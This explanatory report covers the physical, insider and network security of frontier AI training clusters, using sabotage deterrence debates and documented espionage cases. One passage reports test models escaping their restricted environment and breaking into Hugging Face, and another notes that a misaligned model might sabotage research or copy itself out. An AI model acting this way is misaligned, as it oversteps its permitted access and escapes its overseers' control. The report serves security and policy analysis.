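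MAIM is hard to reconcile with ordinary security advice. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend that states avoid protecting AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation, whereas RAND's highest security levels are meant to defeat state operations. If a laboratory made its cluster impossible to sabotage, a rival state might conclude that the laboratory's country was preparing to dominate it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be missiles, which would make the stand-off dangerously unstable.

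Critics doubt the threats would be credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, Mazarr points out that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. How strong this objection is depends on how concentrated AI development is. Disabling Colossus 2 would remove only about 8% of the computing capacity that Epoch AI tracks. But if one laboratory were far ahead and could train its next model at only one site, a rival would need to hit far fewer targets.

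A state also has to know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals can't observe each other's progress as reliably as MAIM requires. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, force can stop dangerous AI only if outsiders can detect a certain level of progress and interrupting the work at that point prevents what would follow. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks an intelligence recursion could be over in days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond.

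Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months to years. They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. US generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet no state has taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND also object that a country that gives up its AI programme to avoid sabotage loses the same thing the sabotage would have taken, so it might as well keep going and hope the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a country that kept going would still have to divert money from research to protection, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This answers only part of the objection, because a country that expects to win may think the extra cost worthwhile.

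Other critics reject the premise that one country could get far ahead. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubts that MAIM would work. He and Oscar Delaney say the United States and China are probably only months apart. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so there would be no single moment when a rival must strike or lose. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, think automated research could turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one.

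Mazarr's most important objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The Cold War never became a direct war because neither side could win by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. A misread satellite image could then start a war. He would rather both governments promised not to attack each other's AI projects, while dispersing and hardening their own so that an attack would achieve little.

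The disagreement is mostly about whether threats of sabotage would keep the peace. If MAIM's supporters are right about why states would attack, a state might try covert sabotage whether or not any government adopts the doctrine, so the owner of a leading cluster has to plan for it. But no state is publicly known to have attacked a training run to prevent superintelligence.

### What is publicly known about state espionage

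No government or company has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier model. Officials and journalists often describe distillation as theft, which can make headlines misleading. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) is about the September advisory on companies that query US models in bulk. The Washington Examiner wrote that the foreign entities in Kratsios's memo were "cracking into" US networks, although their campaigns involved distillation.

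There is much better evidence that states break into technology companies. Coin Insider reports that, by CrowdStrike's count, groups linked to China carried out over 58% of the targeted break-ins by states at technology companies in the 12 months to March 2026. CrowdStrike names five of these groups. But the figure covers the whole sector, and an intruder who can read a company's email is still far from being able to copy a 2,000-gigabyte file.

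The best-known breach of a leading laboratory happened in early 2023, when someone got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, the intruder took details about the design of the company's technology, but apparently no training data, algorithms or customer data. The reports raised fears that a state could get in too.

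Attackers can also reach the laboratories' secrets through their suppliers. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) describes a wave of attacks on software used across the AI industry, in which hackers stole private information and installed backdoors on developers' computers. Google's threat researchers linked one of the largest attacks to North Korea. Hackers also stole and auctioned data from Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic. CAIS thinks the stolen data could be worth billions of dollars. If so, Mercor held an asset comparable in value to the training site in the example, with a fraction of a laboratory's security budget.

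A spy can also rent space near the target. Many companies use colocation, in which several tenants put their servers in one building and share its power, cooling and network connections. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, warn that American and Chinese companies already lease space in the same buildings, some of which hold model weights. A hostile tenant would have a legitimate reason to enter the building and might plant a device or tamper with hardware. Shah and Feldman compare this risk to that of a Chinese-owned data facility near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming, which US officials shut down in 2024 for fear of surveillance. The Wyoming case shows that the government takes physical proximity seriously, but it is not evidence that anyone has stolen weights this way.

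In November 2026, allegations emerged that China had used a woman as a spy to get close to Jensen Huang. Huang told Congress he didn't believe she was a spy, and Beijing called the claims a smear, according to PBS News' *China dismisses claims of spy plot involving Nvidia CEO Huang* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports in *Nvidia's Huang rejects spy allegations in U.S. congressional hearing* (2026) that the FBI has assessed that US intelligence doesn't show her to be a Chinese intelligence officer or asset.

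The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. A company may not notice that someone has copied a file, or it may notice and keep quiet, as OpenAI did about its 2023 breach until press reports revealed it the following year. An intelligence service that obtained a model would also have good reason to hide it, because rivals who found out would start looking for the leak. But Chinese laboratories have put a lot of effort into distillation, which they would need less if they already had the weights of the best US models. The public record is consistent with either a few secret thefts or none.

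### How AI changes the attacker's costs

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in which the attackers used its Claude Code tool. It attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, Fortune (2025) reported. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies. AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and some of the break-ins succeeded, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes* (2025). Beijing denied any involvement, The Express Tribune reported.

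Automation on this scale makes more attacks worthwhile. Suppose skilled labour accounts for $60 million of the $100 million operation, and AI does 80% of that labour at negligible cost. The operation then costs $52 million, which is less than the average return of $60 million from the ordinary data centre, so attacking it becomes worthwhile. At the training site, the break-even chance of success falls from 2% to about 1%.

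Attacks that take fewer resources therefore expose ordinary companies that were previously not worth attacking. They also let weaker attackers target a frontier cluster. RAND's OC4 operation needs 100 people, and many governments would struggle to find that many experienced hackers. If AI did most of the work, a country with 20 might attempt something similar.

The saving is probably smaller for the hardest targets. The 80 to 90% figure covers the tactical part of one hacking campaign, and an operation against a well-defended cluster may also require someone to enter a building, tamper with a shipment or win an employee's trust over several months. AI is starting to help with recruitment too. The FBI's counterintelligence chief, Roman Rozhavsky, has warned that foreign services now do much of their recruiting online and that AI has changed how they approach insiders, according to a summary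 by the law firm Steptoe.

Companies that build these models expect attacks to increase soon. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some signatories sell security products or AI models for defence, so they benefit if customers heed the warning. But a month earlier, models that OpenAI was testing had escaped their restricted environment and broken into part of the AI platform Hugging Face with no outside attacker directing them, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported.

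### Copies at serving sites

The attack on the $5 billion training site makes sense only if the thief can't get the same weights more easily elsewhere. Once a company releases a model, the thief usually can, because the company has to run complete copies of the weights to answer customers' requests, often at many sites and on computers that accept traffic from the internet.

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of weight security, told AI Frontiers for *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that there is no way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract its weights. Cryptographers have had decades to make sure that an attacker can't recover a key by watching a system use it millions of times. Model weights have no comparable protection yet, and researchers have already recovered parts of an OpenAI model by querying it.

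A thief will choose the copy that is easiest to steal. Suppose an attack on the training site costs $200 million and has a 2% chance of success, while an attack on a serving site costs $50 million and has a 10% chance. If the weights are worth $5 billion, the first attack returns $100 million on average, which is less than it costs, while the second returns $500 million. Spending more on security at the training site would not prevent the theft from the serving site.

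In this respect, concentration helps the defender. In the earlier example, $250 million of security at one site cut a thief's chance of success from 40% to just under 7%. If the company split the same budget across 25 sites with complete copies, each would get $10 million, and a thief would have a one-in-three chance at any of them. The real difference may be smaller, because a company can use the same security software and hardware designs at every site. But it still has to hire guards, vet technicians and inspect equipment at each one.

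The United States concentrated people for the same reason during the Manhattan Project, when it built the secret town of Los Alamos to design the atomic bomb. Soviet intelligence still had sources inside, even though guards controlled who entered and the authorities monitored communication with the outside world.

Nevo doesn't think a modern laboratory would have to go this far. Most of its staff can work without direct access to a frontier model's full weights, so the strictest rules would apply only to small groups. This is easier to arrange if the weights are in one place. A company could also keep its newest model at one isolated site and serve older models from many.

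Dispersal is more useful against sabotage. If a model runs at 25 sites, destroying one barely interrupts the service and leaves 24 copies of the weights. Mazarr recommends spreading out AI infrastructure for this reason, but each extra copy, like a backup checkpoint, gives thieves another target.

The training cluster may be one of the harder places to steal a released model's weights. A thief who wants an unreleased model or the latest checkpoint has fewer choices, because those copies are mostly at the training cluster and the sites the company uses for its own research. A saboteur who wants to stop a training run has to disrupt the cluster itself or something it depends on, such as its power supply, suppliers or staff.

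## Who the insiders are and what they can reach

Thousands of people pass a training cluster's outer defences on a working day. Researchers log in to start experiments, technicians replace failed servers, and builders work on the next hall. Very few of them would steal or break anything, but an attacker who gets one of them to help, or takes over their account, gains whatever access that person's job requires.

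### Access by job

Researchers know the most about training methods. They write the code, see which experiments failed, and can pass on an idea in conversation. Many also use unreleased models every day, though few need direct access to the weights.

Cluster engineers keep the machines running. They may know little about why a training recipe works, but some can open the storage that holds the checkpoints or use the management network, which controls every server. An engineer with full privileges could copy a model, delete its backups or halt a run.

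AI laboratories often don't employ the people closest to the hardware they use. Anthropic trains on Amazon's machines at New Carlisle and rents capacity at the two Colossus sites. A cloud company's technicians can touch servers that hold a laboratory's weights even if they have no account on the laboratory's systems. Chip suppliers' engineers write the firmware the servers run and may need access to a faulty machine to diagnose it.

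Construction and maintenance workers usually have no login, but they can reach the power supply, the cooling and the cable routes. There are also many of them, and turnover is high. At New Carlisle, a cluster was running on a site where construction was still under way.

Data-labelling contractors, who usually work for an outside vendor and may never enter the laboratory's buildings, write and rate answers for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through this kind of work, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, The Next Web's account of the company's August 2026 risk report. These contractors can't see the weights, but they can question models that the public can't. Their answers also go into post-training data, so a dishonest contractor is well placed to poison it.

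### Motives

Money is the simplest motive, and an insider can profit without a foreign buyer. An engineer may want to start a company, impress investors or sell files to whoever pays. Someone leaving for a rival may take documents because they would help in the new job, or because they consider the work their own. Such people mostly want methods, code and designs, because a new employer would struggle to explain how it got a complete set of weights.

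A state can also offer an employee money or a senior post at home, or threaten the employee's relatives. Coercion is especially hard for a company to deal with, because the employee may have passed every check honestly and had no wish to do harm before being threatened.

Other insiders act from conviction. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the atomic bomb because he was a communist. An AI employee might similarly believe that one country shouldn't have a powerful model to itself, or that a training run is dangerous and someone should stop it. Higher pay does little to deter people with such beliefs.

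Careless insiders don't intend harm, but they can cause the same damage as malicious ones. An engineer who leaves a password in shared code gives an intruder the engineer's access, and the intruder's actions will appear in the logs as those of a trusted employee.

These motives often overlap. One person may want a better job, expect to make a fortune and feel loyal to a country, which makes it hard for a court to decide whether a theft was espionage.

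### What an insider saves an attacker

An outsider who wants to steal a model's weights has to break into the company's network, take over a useful account, find the machines that hold the model, and get the file out unnoticed. If each step has a one-in-three chance of success, the attack succeeds about 1.2% of the time. An engineer who already has access to the checkpoints only has to get the file out unnoticed.

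Recruitment can also fail. If one approach in five produces a willing and capable helper, who then has the same one-in-three chance of getting the file out, the overall chance of success is nearly 7%. For weights worth $5 billion to the attacker, the average return rises from about $62 million to $333 million. The attacker also avoids most of the cost of breaking in, such as paying skilled hackers for months and using up zero-days that would be valuable elsewhere.

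An insider can help with a theft just by passing on information. A description of how the company stores its models, or the names of the few people who can approve a transfer, could save a foreign intelligence service months of exploration. Insiders are also useful against a cluster with no internet connection, because staff still have to go in and out.

Using an insider is risky for a state. The person may report the approach, which warns the company that someone is interested, or may confess after an arrest, whereas a hacker working from another country is much harder to put on trial. A state can avoid some of this risk by waiting for people to come forward, for example by advertising grants for engineers who bring useful skills home. It then benefits from what they know without having asked anyone to steal.

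### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents from Google's network to a personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded them to his own computer.

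The documents described the hardware and software of a training cluster: Google's own accelerators and its GPU systems, the network cards that carry traffic between machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. The department does not mention model weights in its account.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company and then founded one of his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In late 2023 he also applied to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, writing that he wanted to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure.

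Ding's lawyers argued at trial that prosecutors had no evidence he meant to use the documents for his company or for China. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) quotes one of them telling the jury that Ding had apparently intended for months to do things "that he never actually did". In January 2026, the jury convicted him on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The Justice Department called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

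On 20 August, less than seven months after Ding was convicted, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions. He ruled that the evidence was too weak to show that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government, which the law requires for economic espionage. He let the theft convictions stand, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. Nothing at trial had indicated that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government or that he planned to give it the secrets. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria as saying that Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

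Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus a day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing against the theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors can also appeal against the acquittal, but as of August they had announced no plan to do so, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

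In October, after the ruling, the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to Ding (Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

The case is much stronger evidence of how little skill an insider needs than of Chinese state espionage, which the court record supports only weakly. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*), yet it went on for about 11 months and yielded detailed designs for an AI supercomputer.

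### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier, and its contents were encrypted. On 9 October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer and Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, an offence that carries up to five years in prison. He is presumed innocent and is awaiting trial.

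According to the complaint, as summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), cameras recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates before the device was discovered, although he was not authorised to attend meetings there. The conversations at risk often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

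OpenAI says that nobody took model weights, source code or customer data. Constantin (2026) reports in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* that the company used its own models to examine the device and identify who had planted it, and that investigators allegedly found a second device in an unattended bag on 5 October. Nothing made public by mid-October showed what the first device had captured, or whether anyone had decrypted it.

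The charge doesn't accuse Alfozan of acting for a foreign government, but prosecutors raised his Saudi connections when they asked the court to keep him in custody. They alleged that a member of the Saudi royal family had been recruiting him by WhatsApp for a job on a planned AI project, as WIRED reported (details in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026)). They also alleged that a Saudi military official had bought tickets home for Alfozan's wife and son, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. A job offer and help for a citizen's family are consistent with espionage, but also with ordinary recruitment and consular support.

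By late November, prosecutors also alleged that Alfozan had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential documents (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). His lawyer argued that the government had admitted finding no new evidence of trade secret theft or of work as a foreign agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrongly assuming the investigation was over. Both arguments appear in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which draws on CNBC's reporting.

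On 24 November the judge who had ordered Alfozan held in October allowed his release on a $1 million bond. The judge cited insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The ruling covered only bail, and a trial could still produce evidence for or against the allegation.

### A departing engineer and a few contractors

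In August 2025 xAI sued an engineer who had left after accepting a job at OpenAI. xAI accuses him of copying confidential files about its Grok models before he left. These are one side's claims in a civil case, but they describe the most ordinary kind of insider theft, in which another American company would benefit. xAI has not announced any loss of model weights.

In another case involving a foreign country, a federal grand jury indicted three engineers for conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies, according to the US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*. Prosecutors allege that the engineers moved confidential data to unauthorised places, including Iran.

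Anthropic's case involved people much less central to the company. In April 2026 an outsider tipped it off that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work. This access remained available for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block biological weapons requests.

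Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. It says nobody took weights, reached customer data or broke into its core networks. The contractors gained access to a restricted model, which is valuable for hacking or distillation, but Anthropic could end that access by cancelling the key.

| Case | Insider's job | Asset involved | Weights taken? | Basis for the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
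| Google (Ding) | Software engineer | Designs for chips, networks and cluster software | None mentioned | Jury verdict on theft, under appeal |
| OpenAI | Product team engineer | Executives' conversations, allegedly also confidential files | No, according to OpenAI | Criminal charge, not yet tried |
| xAI | Engineer leaving for a rival | Confidential files about Grok | None announced | Claims in a civil suit |
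| Anthropic | Data-labelling contractors | Use of restricted models | No, according to Anthropic | Company's own disclosure |

None of these insiders is known to have reached weights, perhaps partly because the files are so large. At 3,000 characters a page, 2,000 pages of plain text take up about 6 megabytes. The 2-trillion-weight model in the earlier example is more than 300,000 times larger. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* describes Alfozan as a member of the product team, and many people in such jobs have no reason to handle weight files. But an insider who carefully copied a model for a foreign service would be the least likely to appear in court.

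### Whether cloud staff count as "sophisticated insiders"

A company's security promises depend on which insiders they cover. In May 2025, Anthropic began applying its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections meant to stop most attackers from stealing model weights. Its policy left out insiders working for states and "sophisticated insiders", which it defined as people who had persistent access to systems that process the weights or could request additional access.

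Critics pointed out that this definition might cover many people outside Anthropic. Amazon and Google, which both compete with Anthropic, run data centres where its models are trained or served, and their managers and technicians can access systems that process the weights. If the definition covers these staff, the promise to stop most attackers excludes possibly hundreds of people with both opportunity and motive, which few readers of the policy would have guessed.

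Anthropic replied that the exclusion is narrower, and that a partner's employee who can touch the machines but has no authorised access to the weights is still in scope. The company's defences therefore have to stop that person. The standard doesn't promise to stop excluded insiders, but Anthropic would still treat a theft by one as a security incident.

Much of the disagreement is about what "authorised" means. A person may have permission to run a model without having permission to copy it to another machine or to work on it without detailed logs. The gap is large if Anthropic excludes everyone with permission to run a model, but it may be a few dozen people if Anthropic excludes only those who could move the weights freely. Anthropic hasn't published a number that would settle this.

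The narrower reading is better for the public but harder for Anthropic to meet, because the defences must work against a technician standing next to the server. Thiergart and colleagues note that chip makers' threat models for protecting data inside an accelerator exclude physical attacks, so a laboratory can't rely on the chip alone and needs contracts, cameras and checks on another company's staff.

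### Two-person approval

Under two-person approval, nobody can carry out a sensitive operation alone. An engineer who tries to copy a checkpoint out of storage is blocked until a second authorised person approves the request. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing this with cryptography, for example by splitting a key so that neither person's share works without the other. A written rule would be weaker, because an administrator could ignore it.

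The protection depends heavily on how many people can approve a transfer. The table below assumes that each person has an independent 1% chance of being compromised.

| People with access | At least one compromised | At least two compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Requiring a second approval cuts the risk by a factor of more than 20 in a group of ten people, but makes almost no difference in a group of 1,000 if compromised insiders can find each other and choose who approves their requests. The US government guidance that the SL5 draft builds on therefore recommends rotating who gives the second approval. If two of 100 people are compromised and the system picks the second approver at random, a request from one has a 1-in-99 chance of going to the other.

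It is optimistic to assume that the two approvers are independent. A state that learns about the two-person rule may try to recruit two people, or deceive the second one with a plausible request. Busy colleagues also tend to approve whatever they are sent, and some work, such as restarting failed machines at night, can't wait for a second person. A company therefore has to reserve double approval for a short list of operations, such as moving weights or using the keys that protect them.

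In the SL5 draft, only people with the highest clearance may enter the protected areas of a building without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including suppliers' technicians, needs a continuous escort, and the company logs what they do. These rules would deal with much of the risk from maintenance staff, but they are expensive at a site where equipment constantly needs repair.

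### Logs and compartments

Logging means recording who opened which file, ran which command or entered which room. It rarely stops a quick theft, but it may reveal a slow one, and it helps investigators afterwards. At OpenAI, camera footage became part of the complaint. The transfer of a 2,000-gigabyte file should be much easier to spot than that of a few documents a week. The large transfer would take about four and a half hours over an ordinary connection of one gigabit per second.

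For 11 months until April 2026, an internal setting at Anthropic disabled the biological weapons classifiers for its human feedback contractors, along with the logging of what the classifiers flagged. The contractors had about 133 million exchanges with the models in that time. Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it could search them later. Its staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the transcripts they read, but they were looking for biological content, not for distillation.

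Monitoring also produces false alarms. Imagine a company with 5,000 staff, five of whom work for foreign states. A system that flags 80% of the spies and 1% of everyone else will flag four spies and about 50 other people. More than nine in ten of the people flagged will be innocent, so the company needs investigators who can clear them quickly and discreetly.

Compartments limit what any one account can access, but they slow research. They would have helped against Ding, who took files ranging from chip designs to cluster software. They help less against a cluster administrator, whose job spans compartments, or against a hidden recorder in a room where executives discuss work from every compartment.

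### Graded vetting and its limits

Checking everyone as thoroughly as a spy agency would is slow and intrusive, so Thiergart and colleagues propose sorting staff into five grades. Those in the lowest grade get baseline checks, sign an ordinary confidentiality agreement and have their accounts audited. For the top two grades, the company interviews candidates and their references and verifies what they say. Staff in the highest grade also accept intensive monitoring of their work on the most sensitive systems and some restrictions after they leave.

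Vetting before hiring misses anyone whose circumstances change later. Insider-threat guidance therefore recommends watching for warning signs during employment, such as a pattern of disgruntled behaviour or conflicts with colleagues. It also warns that using personnel records to look for these signs raises privacy concerns. AI companies face another risk because their staff often argue openly about safety. If managers treat this dissent as a sign of disloyalty, people will stop reporting problems, including security problems.

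A private company can check a candidate's degree, criminal record or former employer, but it can't search intelligence files for contact with a foreign service. Employment and privacy laws also limit what it may ask, and they differ between countries. Thiergart and colleagues call their system the closest a private company can feasibly get to government clearance. They leave open whether it is good enough against the most capable states, or whether governments would have to help by sharing information, using classified contracts or passing new laws.

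Even that might not be enough. British security officials had cleared Fuchs for secret work before he went to Los Alamos.

The vendors that supply contractors are a weaker point still. Many of the vendors that vetted Anthropic's 50,000 contractors had no screening that could stop people seeking chemical or biological weapons, even the less capable ones. Anthropic concluded that, before April 2026, such a person could probably have got a job at one of these vendors. No laboratory can interview 50,000 people and their references, so limiting what these contractors can access is the better protection.

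Vetting is also designed for people, but the SL5 draft counts a misaligned AI model as a distinct form of insider. Such a model might sabotage research or copy itself out.

### Suspicion by nationality

Vetting can easily turn into suspicion of people because of where they come from. The US Justice Department started the China Initiative in 2018 to counter Chinese economic espionage, and ended it in 2022 after critics accused it of singling out scientists of Chinese origin. An internal review found no bias in the prosecutions, but the department accepted that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias. In April 2025, Chhabria said of the Ding case that he couldn't "shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have brought it if a different country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

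Such suspicion could damage the industry it is meant to protect. US laboratories recruit from all over the world. A researcher who expects extra questions, slower promotion and exclusion from the best projects may choose to work elsewhere, and some would go to the countries the vetting is meant to guard against. A laboratory could lose more knowledge this way than through theft.

Nationality is also a poor test. In the earlier example of a company with 5,000 staff and five spies, 1,500 of the staff might come from countries that worry the government, including four of the spies. A rule that treated all 1,500 as suspects would be wrong about 1,496 of them and miss the fifth spy. It would also do nothing about an engineer who takes files to a domestic rival.

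Defenders of vetting reply that a company should base its checks on what a person can access. The strictest rules would then apply to everyone who can move the weights, regardless of nationality, and to few others. If that group has a few dozen members, most researchers would never notice the rules. Two-person approval is fairer still, because it restricts everyone in the same way. It may also protect employees with family abroad, since a foreign intelligence service gains less by threatening someone who can't hand over the weights alone.

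This answers most, but not all, of the objection. An authoritarian government can pressure someone through relatives who live in the country, so serious vetting has to cover those relatives, and the burden will fall mostly on immigrants. That burden would grow if laboratories came to rely on government clearances, which the United States rarely grants to noncitizens. A laboratory that needs both the strongest vetting and the widest choice of researchers would then have to deny some of its best researchers access to its most capable models.

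## Why defences for ordinary data centres do not fit a training cluster

Customers often judge a data centre's security by the published standards it meets. NIST SP 800-53 lists more than 1,000 security measures, known as controls, that US federal agencies and many companies choose from. NIST sorts many of them into low, moderate and high baselines, based on how much harm a breach would do. Under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing security, a company assesses its own risks, picks controls to match, and has an outside auditor certify the process. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm checks a company's controls against general criteria such as confidentiality and availability.

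The Foundation for American Innovation compared these and several other standards with the needs of a single-owner, single-tenant data centre that trains frontier models. It found that the standards work well for the sites they were written for but leave gaps in six areas at a training cluster. Operators therefore either treat a cluster like a traditional data centre or improvise their own controls. Guo and Tomlinson agree with IAPS that no established standard exists for AI data centres.

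| Area | Ordinary enterprise data centre | Frontier training cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Largely between users and separate applications | Mostly between accelerators, at very high speed |
| Management | Different teams run different systems | One management network reaches every server |
| Hardware | Several competing suppliers | A few suppliers with strong bargaining power |
| Saved copies | Business records | The complete model |
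| Response to an alarm | Isolate one machine while the rest keep working | Isolating machines may stop the whole run |
| Signals from equipment | Seldom worth a spy's effort | Could reveal the keys that protect the weights |

The comparison is simpler than many real cases. At New Carlisle, for example, Anthropic trains on Amazon's machines, so the two companies have to agree on who is responsible for each security control.

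### Traffic inside the fabric

SP 800-53 calls for operators to monitor and control traffic at the system's outer boundary and at key points inside it. ISO 27001 includes a control for separating networks, and SOC 2's criteria cover threats from outside the system's boundary. These measures suit a site with natural places to restrict internal traffic. A payroll server rarely needs to contact the public website, so a firewall between them can block almost all traffic.

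A firewall on the network between accelerators would have to let almost everything through, because the accelerators exchange gradients at every training step. They also use remote direct memory access, which lets one machine write straight into another's memory. The operating system doesn't handle this data, so security software running on the operating system can't check it.

The volume of traffic in a training cluster also makes it hard to inspect. If each of 100,000 accelerators has a 400-gigabit-per-second link, the network connecting them can carry 40 million gigabits a second. Even if each inspection device could handle 1,000 gigabits a second, an operator would need 40,000 of them to examine it all. Any delay the devices added would slow the whole training run.

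Scientific supercomputers have similar problems. According to NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025), a draft adaptation of SP 800-53 for supercomputers, encrypting internal traffic may not be practical yet, and operators can use isolated private networks instead. Users need multifactor authentication to enter the system, but machines inside the system may then connect to one another without it. These compromises are reasonable for a laboratory that simulates the weather, but on a training cluster they would leave few barriers in front of an intruder who had already reached the internal network.

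The final version of the overlay (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026) adapts 60 controls and builds on the moderate baseline. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from the high baseline for AI training, then recording where the fabric and management network need something different.

### The management network, firmware and suppliers

The usual standards call for companies to limit administrators' privileges and log their actions. In an enterprise, limited privileges also reduce the damage from a stolen account, because the person who runs the email system usually can't control payroll. A training cluster has no such division, because one management network controls every server.

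Many familiar security tools also run on a server's operating system, while its baseboard management controller and other firmware run beneath it. Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and replacing the disk. An operator following an ordinary recovery plan could therefore wipe and restore a server, then return it to service still compromised.

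The Foundation recommends treating the management network as "Tier-0", a label for systems whose compromise gives an attacker control of everything else. Operators would isolate it, harden every route to the controllers and vet firmware suppliers. NIST already recommends some of this for supercomputers, including separate access routes for administrators and the most detailed logging in the management zone. The management network is easier to secure than the fabric because engineers know most of the necessary measures and can apply them without slowing the training traffic.

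Firmware is harder to secure because the operator depends on its suppliers. SP 800-53 includes controls for buying from a range of suppliers and assessing components before accepting them. ISO 27001 and SOC 2 also call for companies to manage supplier risks. A buyer has most influence when it can switch suppliers, but few companies make the accelerators, network cards and switches that a frontier cluster needs. A laboratory that dislikes one supplier's security might have to rewrite its training software to use another's chips, then wait for them to arrive.

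IAPS points out that proprietary chip designs make it hard for outside researchers to look for weaknesses. Several vendors often share responsibility for the defences, so each may assume that another has dealt with a problem.

### Checkpoints

The usual standards cover backups well as a way to recover from failures, and SP 800-53 also requires companies to protect the confidentiality of backups. But a company still has to recognise how valuable each copy is, and NIST's advice for supercomputers could mislead it. NIST notes that full backups may cost too much because intermediate results change often and have "little innate value". That is usually true of a half-finished simulation, but a half-finished training run may already contain a model worth stealing.

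Checkpoints are also numerous. A cluster that saves one every hour for 90 days makes 2,160 copies, though the operator will normally delete most of them. The operator can't simply lock the rest away like an archive of old accounts, because the programs that restart a run need to read them quickly and researchers may want to test them.

The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system, with strict access controls and checks for file tampering. It also wants standards to name weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical assets. Otherwise, a company could pass an audit with excellent protection for its customer records but much weaker protection for its models.

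### Detecting an intruder without stopping the run

Security teams usually collect logs from many machines and search them for unusual behaviour, but on a large cluster the logging can slow the system down. NIST advises supercomputer operators to concentrate on the management zone, then the access zone, and to give lower priority to storage and computing, which hold the weights in a training cluster.

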